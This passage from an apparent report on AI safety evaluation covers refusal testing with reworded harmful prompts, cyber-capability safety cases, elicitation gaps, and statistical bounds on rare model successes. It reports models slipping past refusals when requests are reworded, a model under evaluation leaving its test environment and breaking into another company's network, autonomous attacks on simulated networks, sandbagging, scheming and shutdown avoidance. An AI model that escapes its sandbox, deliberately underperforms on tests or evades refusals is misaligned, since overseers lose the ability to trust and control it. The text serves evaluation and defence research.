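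LEST's oracle checks whether a model that refuses a harmful request complies with a reworded version. Such a change is evidence against only some claims. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 acknowledges that models "occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts", which a compliant reply would confirm. The researchers judged that 11 of the 29 claims could be tested using refusal, and nine of those had a suitable prompt. They often disagreed at this step, with an agreement score of 0.457 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

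| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety claims found | 31 | 25 | 56 |
| Testable by prompting | 20 | 9 | 29 |
| Testable by refusal | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Testable by refusal, with a benchmark prompt | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Contradicted by a confirmed counterexample | 5 | 1 | 6 |

Software then reworded the prompts in seven ways, including swapping in synonyms, inserting or deleting an adjective or adverb, paraphrasing the whole request, and replacing one social group with another. Automatic checks discarded versions that were ungrammatical, changed the meaning too much or barely differed from the original, leaving 1,836 reworded prompts. In effect, LEST tests a metamorphic relation: a model that refuses a harmful request should also refuse the same request in other words.

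Both models refused more than 95% of the original prompts. Three other language models judged, by majority vote, whether each reply was a refusal or compliance. By their count, the two models switched from refusal to compliance 312 times. Three researchers examined all 312 cases by hand and confirmed only 19.

### Why most of the failures disappeared

In 159 of the 312 apparent failures, the rewording had removed the harmful intent, so the model had answered a harmless question. Only 28.2% of the prompts behind these failures kept the original intent, compared with 89.3% in a sample of 150 varied prompts that the researchers also checked. The gap is a selection effect, since models are most likely to answer prompts that have lost their harmful meaning. An evaluator therefore cannot confirm that a set of failures is real by checking an ordinary sample of the tests.

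The judges caused many of the remaining errors. In 135 cases the prompt was still harmful or its intent was unclear, and the researchers checked whether the model had really helped. It had helped in 19 and had not in 94, and the other 22 were unclear or disputed. The 94 false alarms are less than 3% of the 3,417 replies in the analysis, but they outnumber the confirmed failures by about five to one. When real failures are this rare, even a fairly accurate judge will be wrong about most of the failures it reports.

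Using several judges does not necessarily help. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automatic judges with 6,642 human labels on replies to jailbreak attempts and direct harmful requests, and found that the judges were on average only slightly better than chance. On some kinds of request, they agreed almost unanimously but were wrong. The sample was hard because it contained only replies that another automatic judge had already marked as harmful, so the same judges may do much better on ordinary replies. Developers also get false alarms in their own tests. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model's score for avoiding hateful content fell from 0.943 to 0.868, and the company traced the low score to translation requests that did not break its rules.

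Missed violations are more dangerous to a claim of absence than false alarms are. False alarms make a model look worse than it is, and a careful evaluator can remove them by hand, but nobody has a reason to look again at a violation that was missed. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two experts checked a judge's labels on 270 replies and found about 10 false alarms but 26 missed violations. Moshood and colleagues checked only the cases their judges had flagged, and acknowledge that they may have missed genuine failures. Anthropic replaced the grader for its harmful-request tests with a newer model, which catches moderate violations that the old one may have passed as harmless. According to *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, the card's evaluators come largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect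 shared assumptions.

### What the counterexamples contradict

The 19 confirmed failures contradict six of the nine claims that LEST could test. Five of the six are claims about Claude, and the evidence against them consists of only two replies. Four were contradicted by the same reply, which was Claude's only confirmed failure on mental health or self-harm. The fifth was contradicted by a reply on fairness. One counterexample is enough to refute a claim that a model never does something, but many statements in a system card describe typical behaviour, and a single exception is much weaker evidence against those.

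The fairness result also depends on how the specification is read. Claude refused a request for slurs against one ethnic group but answered a reworded request about another, and did the same in four repeat runs. Moshood and colleagues count this against Anthropic's statement that the model "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs". In the system card, that phrase ends an explanation of Claude's results on a question-answering test for bias. Accuracy on questions with enough information to answer had fallen from 81.3% to 72.1%, and about 97% of the wrong answers were "cannot be determined". Anthropic attributed these errors to excessive caution, not stereotyping. Moshood and colleagues acknowledge the context but treat the phrase as a general claim. Answering the reworded request was a lapse, but it is debatable whether it contradicts what Anthropic meant, which a conventional tester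 could have settled by asking the specification's writer.

Claude also gave six confirmed harmful replies about violence, but none contradicted either of the two testable claims on that subject, because the prompts did not test those claims. An evaluator who checked only the prompts' category would have recorded the subject as covered and might have reported the claims as refuted. If Claude had refused all of those prompts, the evaluator could just as easily have wrongly cited the refusals in support of both claims.

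For the three claims that survived testing, Moshood and colleagues report "no counterexample observed" and say that this is not verification. They list the two claims without a suitable prompt separately, as "not covered", so that readers don't mistake an untested claim for one that passed. Capability evaluators would do well to use the same labels. The search for counterexamples was limited, because the researchers sent most of the varied prompts to each model only once. When they reran the 312 apparent failures four more times, the judges labelled about 80% of the replies as compliance, so some replies evidently change from run to run. A model that refused a prompt on its only attempt might have complied on another.

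### Changing the prompts or changing the model

Moshood and colleagues call their varied prompts mutations, but LEST changes the tests, whereas classical mutation testing changes the program being tested. Varying the prompts widens the search for failures but gives no mutation score, so the share of real violations LEST would find is unknown. If it had found no counterexamples, a reader could not have told whether the models had no violations or the search was weak. An evaluator could test the search by training a known violation into a copy of the model and checking whether LEST finds it. Password-locked models make a similar check possible for hidden capabilities.

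### Refusing a task and being unable to do it

LEST tests what a model refuses to do, which gives little information about what it cannot do. Anthropic measured both willingness and ability by asking two versions of Claude Opus 4.8 to run simulated influence campaigns on social media. The released version refused essentially from the first message. A version with reduced safety training completed 73.3% of the success criteria in a voter-suppression scenario and 55.1% in one about inflaming social divisions. A refusal test would have found no failure in the released model, although the underlying ability was considerable.

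Although LEST counts a refusal as correct behaviour, a refusal in a capability test leaves it unclear whether the model could have answered correctly. For one multiple-choice biology test, OpenAI therefore also reported the score GPT-5.5 would have had if every refusal had counted as a success. This is the cautious choice for a developer that wants to rule out a capability, because the model can't then appear weak merely by declining to answer.

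The GPT-5.5 card also contains a claim of inability. OpenAI writes that the model does not have the "Critical" capability to attack well-protected systems without human help. To support this, the company gave the model a large computing budget and a set of widely used, hardened software projects. The model produced no working attack of critical severity on any of them in its standard configuration. OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound, since stronger elicitation might reveal more capability. Rewording the request and counting refusals would provide almost no evidence for such a claim. An evaluator has to break the capability into proxy tasks that a model can attempt, and argue that failure on those tasks implies failure on a real attack.

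## A structured argument that a model cannot carry out cyberattacks

Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and rail write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. In November 2024, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) published a template for a safety case about hacking. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could argue that a model, even without safeguards, is too weak to increase the risk of cyberattacks unacceptably. Developers already relied on such inability arguments, often without spelling them out. Goemans and colleagues present the template as a proof of concept, and it contains no test results because the model it describes is hypothetical.

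### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

The template uses a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). A claim is a statement about the world, such as "the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk". That claim is too vague to test directly, so arguments connect it, step by step, to more specific claims that evidence can support. The evidence may be a test score, an independent review or an expert's opinion.

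Most of the template's arguments use either decomposition or substitution. Decomposition breaks a claim into parts. For example, cyber risk is acceptable if the risk from each kind of attack is acceptable. This argument fails if the list of attacks is incomplete. Substitution replaces a claim with one about something similar, such as inferring that a model is poor at finding flaws in real software because it fails a set of tests of that skill. This argument fails if the tests differ from real software in a way that matters. Each argument therefore comes with a side-claim stating what must be true for it to hold. Coverage measures also depend on a complete list, but CAE requires the developer to write that assumption down.

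A defeater is a specific reason why a step in the argument might fail. For example, governments may keep some attack methods secret, so a developer's list of attacks could omit them. Working with national cybersecurity authorities would reduce this problem.

### From cyber risk to a test score

Goemans and colleagues work out one branch of the argument in full, from the overall claim about cyber risk to a test score. Each step needs its own side-claim.

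| Step | Claim | Side-claim |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of attack | Neither conventional nor novel attacks pose an unacceptable risk | Every attack is one or the other |
| Risk models | The system cannot make a technical non-expert as effective as a more skilled attacker | The list of risk models is adequate |
| Proxy tasks | The system scores below a threshold on tests of finding and exploiting flaws | The tests and thresholds represent the real ability |
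| Evaluation settings | It stays below the threshold in each chosen setting | The settings reflect how attackers would use it |
| Results | It scored no higher than the human baseline | The evaluators drew out its full ability |

A risk model names an actor, a method and a target. The actor in the example is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, who has up to $1,000 and several weeks. The method is to find and exploit software flaws, and the target is critical national infrastructure, such as the energy or water supply. The developer has to show that its system cannot make this person as effective as a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience.

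The template's actors range from novices to well-resourced states, so there are many possible combinations of actor, method and target. Developers need to test at least the "easiest" ones, which require the least sophisticated abilities. Goemans and colleagues reason that a system that fails at these is unlikely to be dangerous in the harder ones. This saves a lot of testing, but it assumes that the tasks people find easiest are also the easiest for a model.

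Evaluators cannot let a model attack a real power station, so the next step relies on proxy tasks, which are testable tasks that stand in for the harmful one. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to apply a security skill to find hidden text, the "flag". Scoring is simple, because the solver either finds the flag or doesn't. Establishing what a low score implies about a real attack is much harder, because the exercises have to resemble the steps of such an attack or predict success at it in some other way.

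The threshold needs support as well. Ideally, evaluators would give the same exercises to non-experts and apprentices who have only internet search. Their scores would show how large an improvement makes a practical difference. However, volunteers may try less hard than real attackers, which would distort the baseline.

Goemans and colleagues list two defeaters for this step. A developer under commercial pressure could be tempted to choose tasks that its model performs badly on. Scores on separate tasks may also not show what a model can do when it combines the skills those tasks test.

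Recent results suggest that combining skills matters a great deal. In September 2026, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared that model with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on individual security tasks. Their average success rates were, respectively, 100% and 94% in simulated network attacks, 100% and 85% in finding and exploiting flaws, and 52% and 51% in avoiding detection. Yet of the two, only GPT-6 Astra could complete the whole attack on AISI's Zero Energy network. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a single failure ends it. A model that succeeds at each step 94% of the time would finish only 0.94^32, or about 14%, of its attempts, while one that never fails a step would finish them all. In a real attack, a model can retry a failed step, but a small difference in average scores could still conceal a large difference in how often models complete the whole attack.

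The developer then chooses the settings in which to measure performance. In a fully automated test, the model works alone. In another kind of test, a human evaluator can give it hints. In a human uplift study, people attempt the task with or without the model's help. These studies most closely match the example's claim about a non-expert, but they are expensive. The developer also needs automated tests, because a technically skilled attacker could build an agent that achieves more than a person typing questions into a chat window.

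Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that the template treats every claim as either true or false, and suggest attaching probabilities. A developer can be confident in every step and still have a rather weak argument. The side-claim about kinds of attack is true by definition, but if a developer were 90% sure of each of the other four, and the four were independent, the chance that all of them hold would be 0.9^4, or about 66%.

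### Attacks that nobody has imagined

Attacks are either conventional, using techniques that security experts have already observed, or novel, using methods that are still unknown. These two categories cover every possible attack, but only because the novel category includes anything the developer has failed to think of, and a developer cannot design a test for a risk that no one has imagined.

The template therefore relies on monitoring for novel attacks after release. The developer has to show that it watches the use of its system and the wider threat landscape, that it will revise the safety case if a new risk appears, and that it can take the system offline quickly. This is no longer an argument from inability, because the model may turn out to be capable of something harmful and the developer is relying on noticing in time.

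Harm could occur faster than the developer can respond, and a company has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product. Withdrawal is also ineffective for an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights and copies will remain. AISI found that the best open-weight models lagged the frontier in cyber ability by 6 to 10 months in 2025 and by less in later tests, though it cautioned that open-weight models may not match the most recent jumps. Unlisted behaviour can also appear before release. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a model under evaluation at OpenAI left its test environment and broke into another company's network.

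### The elicitation gap in agent tests

An agent test measures a model together with its scaffolding (also called a harness), which is the software that gives the model tools, returns the results of its actions and keeps it working over many steps. The elicitation gap can come from a weakness in any part of this software, or from a budget that runs out too soon.

Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cybersecurity services, tested 18 models on breaking into a live network. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only Claude Mythos finished, but a cheap harness then closed the gap between it and the other models. The original ranking was therefore weak evidence that the other models lacked the ability, since it reflected the test software as much as the models. Booz Allen concluded that evaluating models in isolation "materially understates the risk" and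 that assessments should cover the full system.

Token budgets matter just as much. The Decoder reported that on "The Last Ones", the small simulated company network on which AISI tested Mythos Preview, older models such as GPT-4o stopped improving early, while the newest made rapid progress after the first million tokens. A test that stopped at a million tokens would have missed most of the difference. AISI allows more tokens for harder tasks, with 2.5 million for beginner and apprentice capture-the-flag exercises, 50 million for practitioner and expert ones, and 100 million for its simulated networks.

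On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. A limit of 50 million would have stopped at least half of its runs before they succeeded, and a limit of 2.5 million would have stopped the median run about 3% of the way through. An evaluator using the smaller limit might well have recorded that the model was completely unable to do it.

Goemans and colleagues base the required elicitation effort on the attacker's skill. Modest elicitation may be enough for a risk model about an unskilled attacker. For a skilled one, evaluators should combine good prompts with tools, scaffolding and fine-tuning, and keep refining them until further work brings little improvement. By that standard, the April test of Mythos Preview could show ability but not its limits, because the model's performance was still rising when the budget ran out.

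Even a thorough search can miss improvements that attackers have reasons to keep secret, and a state may have a private collection of software flaws that would make much better training material than the evaluators' own. The template's remedy is a conservative threshold, low enough that a model could perform somewhat better in the real world than in the test and still be harmless. To choose this margin sensibly, a developer needs to know roughly how much the results could improve with better elicitation. The Booz Allen and Zero Energy figures suggest that better elicitation can turn failure into success.

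The template also covers deliberate sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought models were very unlikely to be capable of it. They proposed fine-tuning as a check but acknowledged that it could fail if the training examples were poor or the model did not generalise from them.

### How long the negative results lasted

Evidence that models cannot carry out cyberattacks can quickly go out of date. Before April 2025, no model could complete AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag exercises. A year later, AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that Mythos Preview also became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", one of AISI's simulated networks for practising attacks, that same month, and that GPT-5.5 soon became the second, succeeding in 2 of 10 attempts.

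AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers the harder Zero Energy network. The network simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. The models had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network and received no instructions beyond that goal. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold has a similar condition, which is that a model can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal.

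| Model | Outcome | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every run | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Both median costs are well within the $1,000 that the GovAI template allows its technical non-expert. AISI did not measure how much the models would help such a person, so the template's example claim remains untested in that form. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues still regarded attacks by autonomous AI systems as speculative and built their argument around help for human attackers, but two years later the clearest evidence concerns autonomous attacks.

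The successes also have limits as evidence. A configuration error let the models skip the outermost stage of the attack. The network had automated protection but no security team to respond to an intrusion. One Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. However, AISI noted that better scaffolding, larger budgets or human guidance could improve the models' results.

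An error in the models' favour weakens a claim that they have a capability. But if the same error was present during GPT-5.6 Sol's runs, it strengthens the claim that this model lacks the capability, because the model failed even with an unintended advantage.

The negative results lasted for very different lengths of time:

| Negative result | What happened next | How long it held |
|---|---|---|
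| Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the earlier models, did not complete "The Last Ones" | Mythos Preview completed it in April 2026 | As a limit on the best models, about two months from Opus 4.6's release |
| No model had completed "Cooling Tower" by April 2026 | A newer Mythos Preview checkpoint completed it in May | About a month |
| Irregular saw no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets in September 2026 | The same model solved Zero Energy, a different target, in AISI's December results | Under three months, if Zero Energy counts as fully hardened |
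| GPT-5.6 Sol did not solve Zero Energy | Newer models did, in results published on the same day | Still stands for that model |

*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported the "Cooling Tower" result on 15 May. Zero Energy had no human defenders, so whether December's result overturns Irregular's finding depends on what "fully hardened" means.

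A reader who took any of the four results as a limit on AI in general, or expected it to last, would have been wrong. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI itself had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer". A developer therefore needs to give a negative result an expiry date or a condition for repeating the test, such as the release of a stronger model or better scaffolding.

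A proxy suite can also become too easy to be useful. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, so the suite can no longer support an inability argument for that model. The same problem has affected tests of research ability.

### An external review of Google DeepMind's inability case

Google DeepMind published an argument that a real model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was incapable of scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) reports an outside assessment of that argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the assessment for three months, with limited contact with the company.

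The core of DeepMind's argument has this form:

```
Severe harm through scheming requires stealth AND situational awareness.
The model lacks stealth OR lacks situational awareness.
Therefore the model cannot cause severe harm through scheming.
```

Stealth here means the ability to avoid detection as well as the most skilled humans do, and situational awareness means a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. The conclusion follows from the two premises, but testing the model provides evidence only about the second. The first is a necessity premise, a claim about what anyone would need to cause the harm. If it is false, even perfect tests of stealth and situational awareness cannot show that the model is safe.

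DeepMind supported the necessity premise partly with the claim that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues looked for counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after deploying faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes. Neither incident involved exceptional stealth.

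CrowdStrike is a better counterexample than Knight Capital. DeepMind's safety case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers used their own definition, which includes losses above $1 billion from a single incident. Knight Capital lost less than half that. A defender of DeepMind could object that both incidents were accidents, so nobody had a harmful purpose to conceal, whereas a scheming model would. This objection supports the necessity premise but not the claim about humans, which was not limited to deliberate harm. The reviewers also found that DeepMind supported that claim only with an intuitive analogy, without worked examples or case studies.

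Barrett and colleagues also found that the safety case lacked a system model, a description of exactly what it covered. Readers could not tell whether "the AI model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, memory and safeguards. "Internal deployment" could have meant use by a few research teams or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The omission directly weakens the inability claim, because a result for the language model alone may not apply to the same model with tools.

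The case also listed no observation that would invalidate it. This matters because the underlying abilities are commercially useful, and developers are trying to improve some of them.

Barrett and colleagues judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro performed poorly on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in deployment. They noted that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging. They also argued that behavioural tests of a black box cannot on their own justify such a high-stakes decision, much as Dijkstra had concluded about his multiplication circuit.

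The reviewers applied a demanding standard. They could not establish whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research, and they assessed it as though a deployment decision depended on it. Some of the gaps would be much less serious in an exploratory paper.

The best defence of inability arguments is that they let others see and criticise their weak steps. Barrett and colleagues could look for counterexamples to the necessity premise because DeepMind had written it down, and they praised the company's case as unusually explicit. A developer that publishes low test scores and declares its model safe relies on similar premises but gives critics much less to examine. Goemans and colleagues likewise expect the template to reveal specific points of disagreement, even if some of its claims prove false.

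Listing a weakness does not remove it. DeepMind listed several defeaters of its own, but according to the review it neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable. Many of these steps will continue to depend on expert judgement, but the number of failed attempts needed to support a claim about a model's success rate can be calculated.

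## What zero successes in a fixed number of trials can prove

Suppose that a model attempts a task n times and fails every time. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^n. A model with a high success rate would be very unlikely to fail so consistently, so an evaluator can rule out every rate that makes the probability less than 5%. The highest rate that remains is the 95% upper limit:

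```
(1 - p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n)     (roughly 3/n)
```

The rule of three approximates the 95% upper confidence limit on a model's success rate, after n attempts with no successes, as 3/n. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 100 failures, the exact limit is 2.95%. A model with that success rate has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 100 attempts, so the evaluator cannot rule out that repeating the test would reverse its result.

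| Failures without a success | Upper limit on the success rate | Chance that a model at the limit succeeds at least once in 1,000 more attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 2.95% | Over 99.9% |
| 299 | 1% | Over 99.9% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 99.7% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 9.5% |

If all ten of Mythos Preview's attempts at "The Last Ones" had failed, a success rate as high as about 26% could not have been ruled out at 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 0.1% would take 2,995 runs without a success, which is expensive for long tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy had a median cost of $168, and at that price 2,995 runs would cost about $500,000.

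The 95% confidence level means that a model with a success rate of 0.1% or more will get through 2,995 attempts without a success at most 5% of the time. The probability that a particular model's rate is below 0.1% need not be 95%, because it also depends on how likely that was before the test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) instead derives the required strength of evidence from how bad each kind of mistake would be. If a regulator starts from even odds and considers releasing a dangerous model 100 times as bad as a needless delay, the evidence has to shift the odds by a factor of 100. Shifting them that far towards a rate of 0.05% and away from one of 0.1% takes 9,204 attempts without a success.

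However many failures the evaluator collects, the upper limit on the success rate never reaches zero. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 warning that observing no events does not justify concluding that there is no risk. The evaluator can still claim that the rate is below a stated limit and control the chance of being wrong.

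### Planning the test

The evaluator has to choose the limit and the stopping rule before starting. Someone who restarts the count after every success will eventually record 299 failures in a row, even from a model that succeeds 1% of the time.

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a 2026 workshop paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, treats the claim that a model lacks a capability as a one-sided hypothesis test. The evaluator starts by assuming that the model's success rate is at or above a safety threshold, and rejects this assumption only if the model succeeds too rarely to be consistent with it. The evaluator can still accept the claim after a few successes if the sample is large enough. For a threshold of 1%, the evaluator could accept it after no successes in 299 trials, one in 473 or two in 628.

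Allowing some successes makes the test more likely to confirm that a model is below the threshold when it really is. The chance that a test confirms a true claim is its statistical power. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates that an event with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only about a 22% chance of never occurring in the 299 trials.

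Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited negative results were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. A test of 50 trials, for example, cannot show that a success rate is below 1%, because even if all 50 trials fail, the rate could be as high as 5.8%. The models may still have lacked the capabilities, but the tests were too small to establish that.

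A sequential test can reduce the number of trials. After each trial, the evaluator compares how well two possible success rates fit the results so far, and stops once one fits much better. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. To distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 0.1%, with at most a 5% chance of error either way, a fixed test needs 628 trials. A sequential test can stop after 326 straight failures, and each success adds about 254 to the number of failures required. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would need roughly 400 trials on average. The zero-success test needs only 299, but the same model would succeed at least once, and so fail the test, about a quarter of the time.

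Testing several capabilities raises the chance of wrongly clearing at least one. If a model is exactly at the limit for 20 unrelated capabilities and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing it, the chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among the 20 tests, leaving 0.25% for each. A claim that a rate is below 0.1% then requires 5,989 failures per capability instead of 2,995, or nearly 120,000 in total. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a version of the Simes correction, which considers the strength of all the results together.

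A developer needs a correction for multiple tests if it reports each capability separately and wants to be 95% sure that no clearance is wrong. It does not need one if it will declare the model safe only when the model passes all 20 tests. A model that is above the limit for even one capability has at most a 5% chance of passing that capability's test, so it has at most a 5% chance of being wrongly declared safe.

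### What the calculation assumes

The trials have to be a random sample of the tasks that matter. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that a score on a standard test set predicts performance on other questions from that set, but real tasks do not come from a test set. Without some assumption about how the test set relates to real tasks, failures on it place no limit on the system's success rate on those tasks. Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. On one measure of textual similarity, benchmark prompts scored 0.18 when compared with each other and 0.057 when compared with real queries. The benchmarks therefore differ from ordinary use, but they may be much closer to attackers' requests, of which Kaur knows of no large public collection.

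The trials also have to be independent. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that fails on one is likely to fail on its siblings. A standard correction estimates the effective number of trials:

```
effective n = n / (1 + (m - 1) * r)

m = average number of prompts in a family
r = correlation between results in the same family
```

With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, 300 failures are equivalent to about 88 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 3.3%. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends modelling the correlation directly. Independence is hardest to achieve when an expert adapts each prompt to the last reply. Kaur counts a campaign of a hundred such prompts as a single trial. An independent repeat would have to start again with a different expert or random seed and share no information with the first.

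Published results do not always make the unit clear. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were judged more harmful than the refusal. Kaur notes that readers can therefore calculate the rate per prompt but not the rate per response, even though users receive individual responses.

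The calculated upper limit holds only if the judge recognises every success. If the judge catches only half of them, the true limit is twice as high, so a success rate of up to 5.9% is still possible after 100 recorded failures.

Finally, the calculated limit reflects the model's capability only if the model tries to succeed. A model that recognises the test and deliberately fails will fail in 3,000 trials as easily as in 100, and the limit then describes only its behaviour under test.

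### Tasks with several steps

The bound applies to single attempts, but someone who wants to misuse a model can make many. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) study what a record of failures implies about a long series of attempts. They consider tasks that a model must complete in stages, or milestones. Because full successes are rare, evaluators sometimes test each stage separately by starting the model from a prepared state at that milestone.

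Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues take their example from a published evaluation of two Gemini 1.0 models. On a four-milestone task called "Implement paper", each model failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. The researchers calculated how many further attempts, each at one milestone, a model could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

The answer depends on how much progress the model loses when it fails. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, the record supports a lower bound of 169 attempts by a formula and 185 by a more exact computer calculation. If the model keeps each milestone it has passed, the lower bound is only 10.

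The figures differ because a model that keeps its progress has more ways to succeed than one that restarts after every failure. The worst case that the 40 failures allow is a success rate of about 8.8% at every milestone. A model that restarts must pass all four milestones in a row, which at that rate has a probability of 0.088^4, or about 1 in 16,600. A model that keeps its progress needs only four successes somewhere among its attempts. Real agents often save files and notes, so the less favourable figure, for a model that keeps its progress, is important.

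Both figures assume, without testing it, that success rates from the prepared states are at least as high as those the model would achieve in use, regardless of what happened earlier. This assumption fails if the model learns from its attempts, finds a route that skips a milestone, or benefits from a shared condition that makes all its attempts succeed together. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also cite earlier work reporting that milestone-based estimates can understate how often models complete the whole task.

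### Very low rates

The same arithmetic applies when engineers try to show that aircraft software almost never fails, except that the rare event is a program failure instead of a model's success. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for an average of about 10 billion hours before failing, so observing one failure would take about 1.14 million years of testing with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

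Capability claims can require similarly low rates when a model has many users. Suppose a developer wants to be 95% confident that a million attempts after release have at least a 95% chance of all failing. The success rate would have to be below about 1 in 20 million, and establishing that would take 58 million consecutive failures in testing.

Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly. If a system handles one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.32 years. Short questions to a language model may allow a similar time saving because an evaluator can run many at once, but attacks that take 15 hours each do not.

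Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, attributed the limit to a shortage of information. They studied models that predict a program's reliability from its record of failures and repairs, and argued that no improvement in those models could replace a very long period of observation. Engineers find and remove the common faults early, so the remaining faults are rare. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

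Littlewood and Strigini also warn that a program's reliability can differ greatly from one user to another, so test cases must be statistically representative of its use. In their analysis, combining test results with other evidence, such as good engineering practice, raised the level of reliability engineers could demonstrate, but not enough for the most demanding requirements.

### Estimating behaviour that has not appeared

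An evaluator can sometimes estimate the chance of seeing new behaviour from the behaviours that appeared only once. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, approximates the probability that the next observation belongs to a new category. It is the number of categories seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. Software engineers have applied it to fuzzing, which is running a program on many automatically generated inputs. If 10,000 inputs produce 12 kinds of behaviour that each occur once, the chance that the next input produces a new kind is about 0.12%.

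This estimate, like the zero-success bound, depends on sampling inputs from the same source. It covers all unseen behaviour together, so it does not show whether a new behaviour would be a harmless error message or a dangerous ability. The estimate is zero if every observed kind of behaviour has appeared at least twice, but a very rare behaviour could still exist.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each prompt. A model's replies vary, so a prompt that usually fails to produce a behaviour may still produce it once in 10,000 tries. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. The evaluator measures this probability for a set of prompts, then extrapolates from the ten highest values to estimate the maximum among many more prompts. On a suitable scale, the highest values lie close to a straight line when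 plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts.

When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also generated 100,000 sets of instructions for a model acting as an assistant in various fields, and forecast the highest probability that it would choose an answer that involved, for example, seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for a simpler statistical method.

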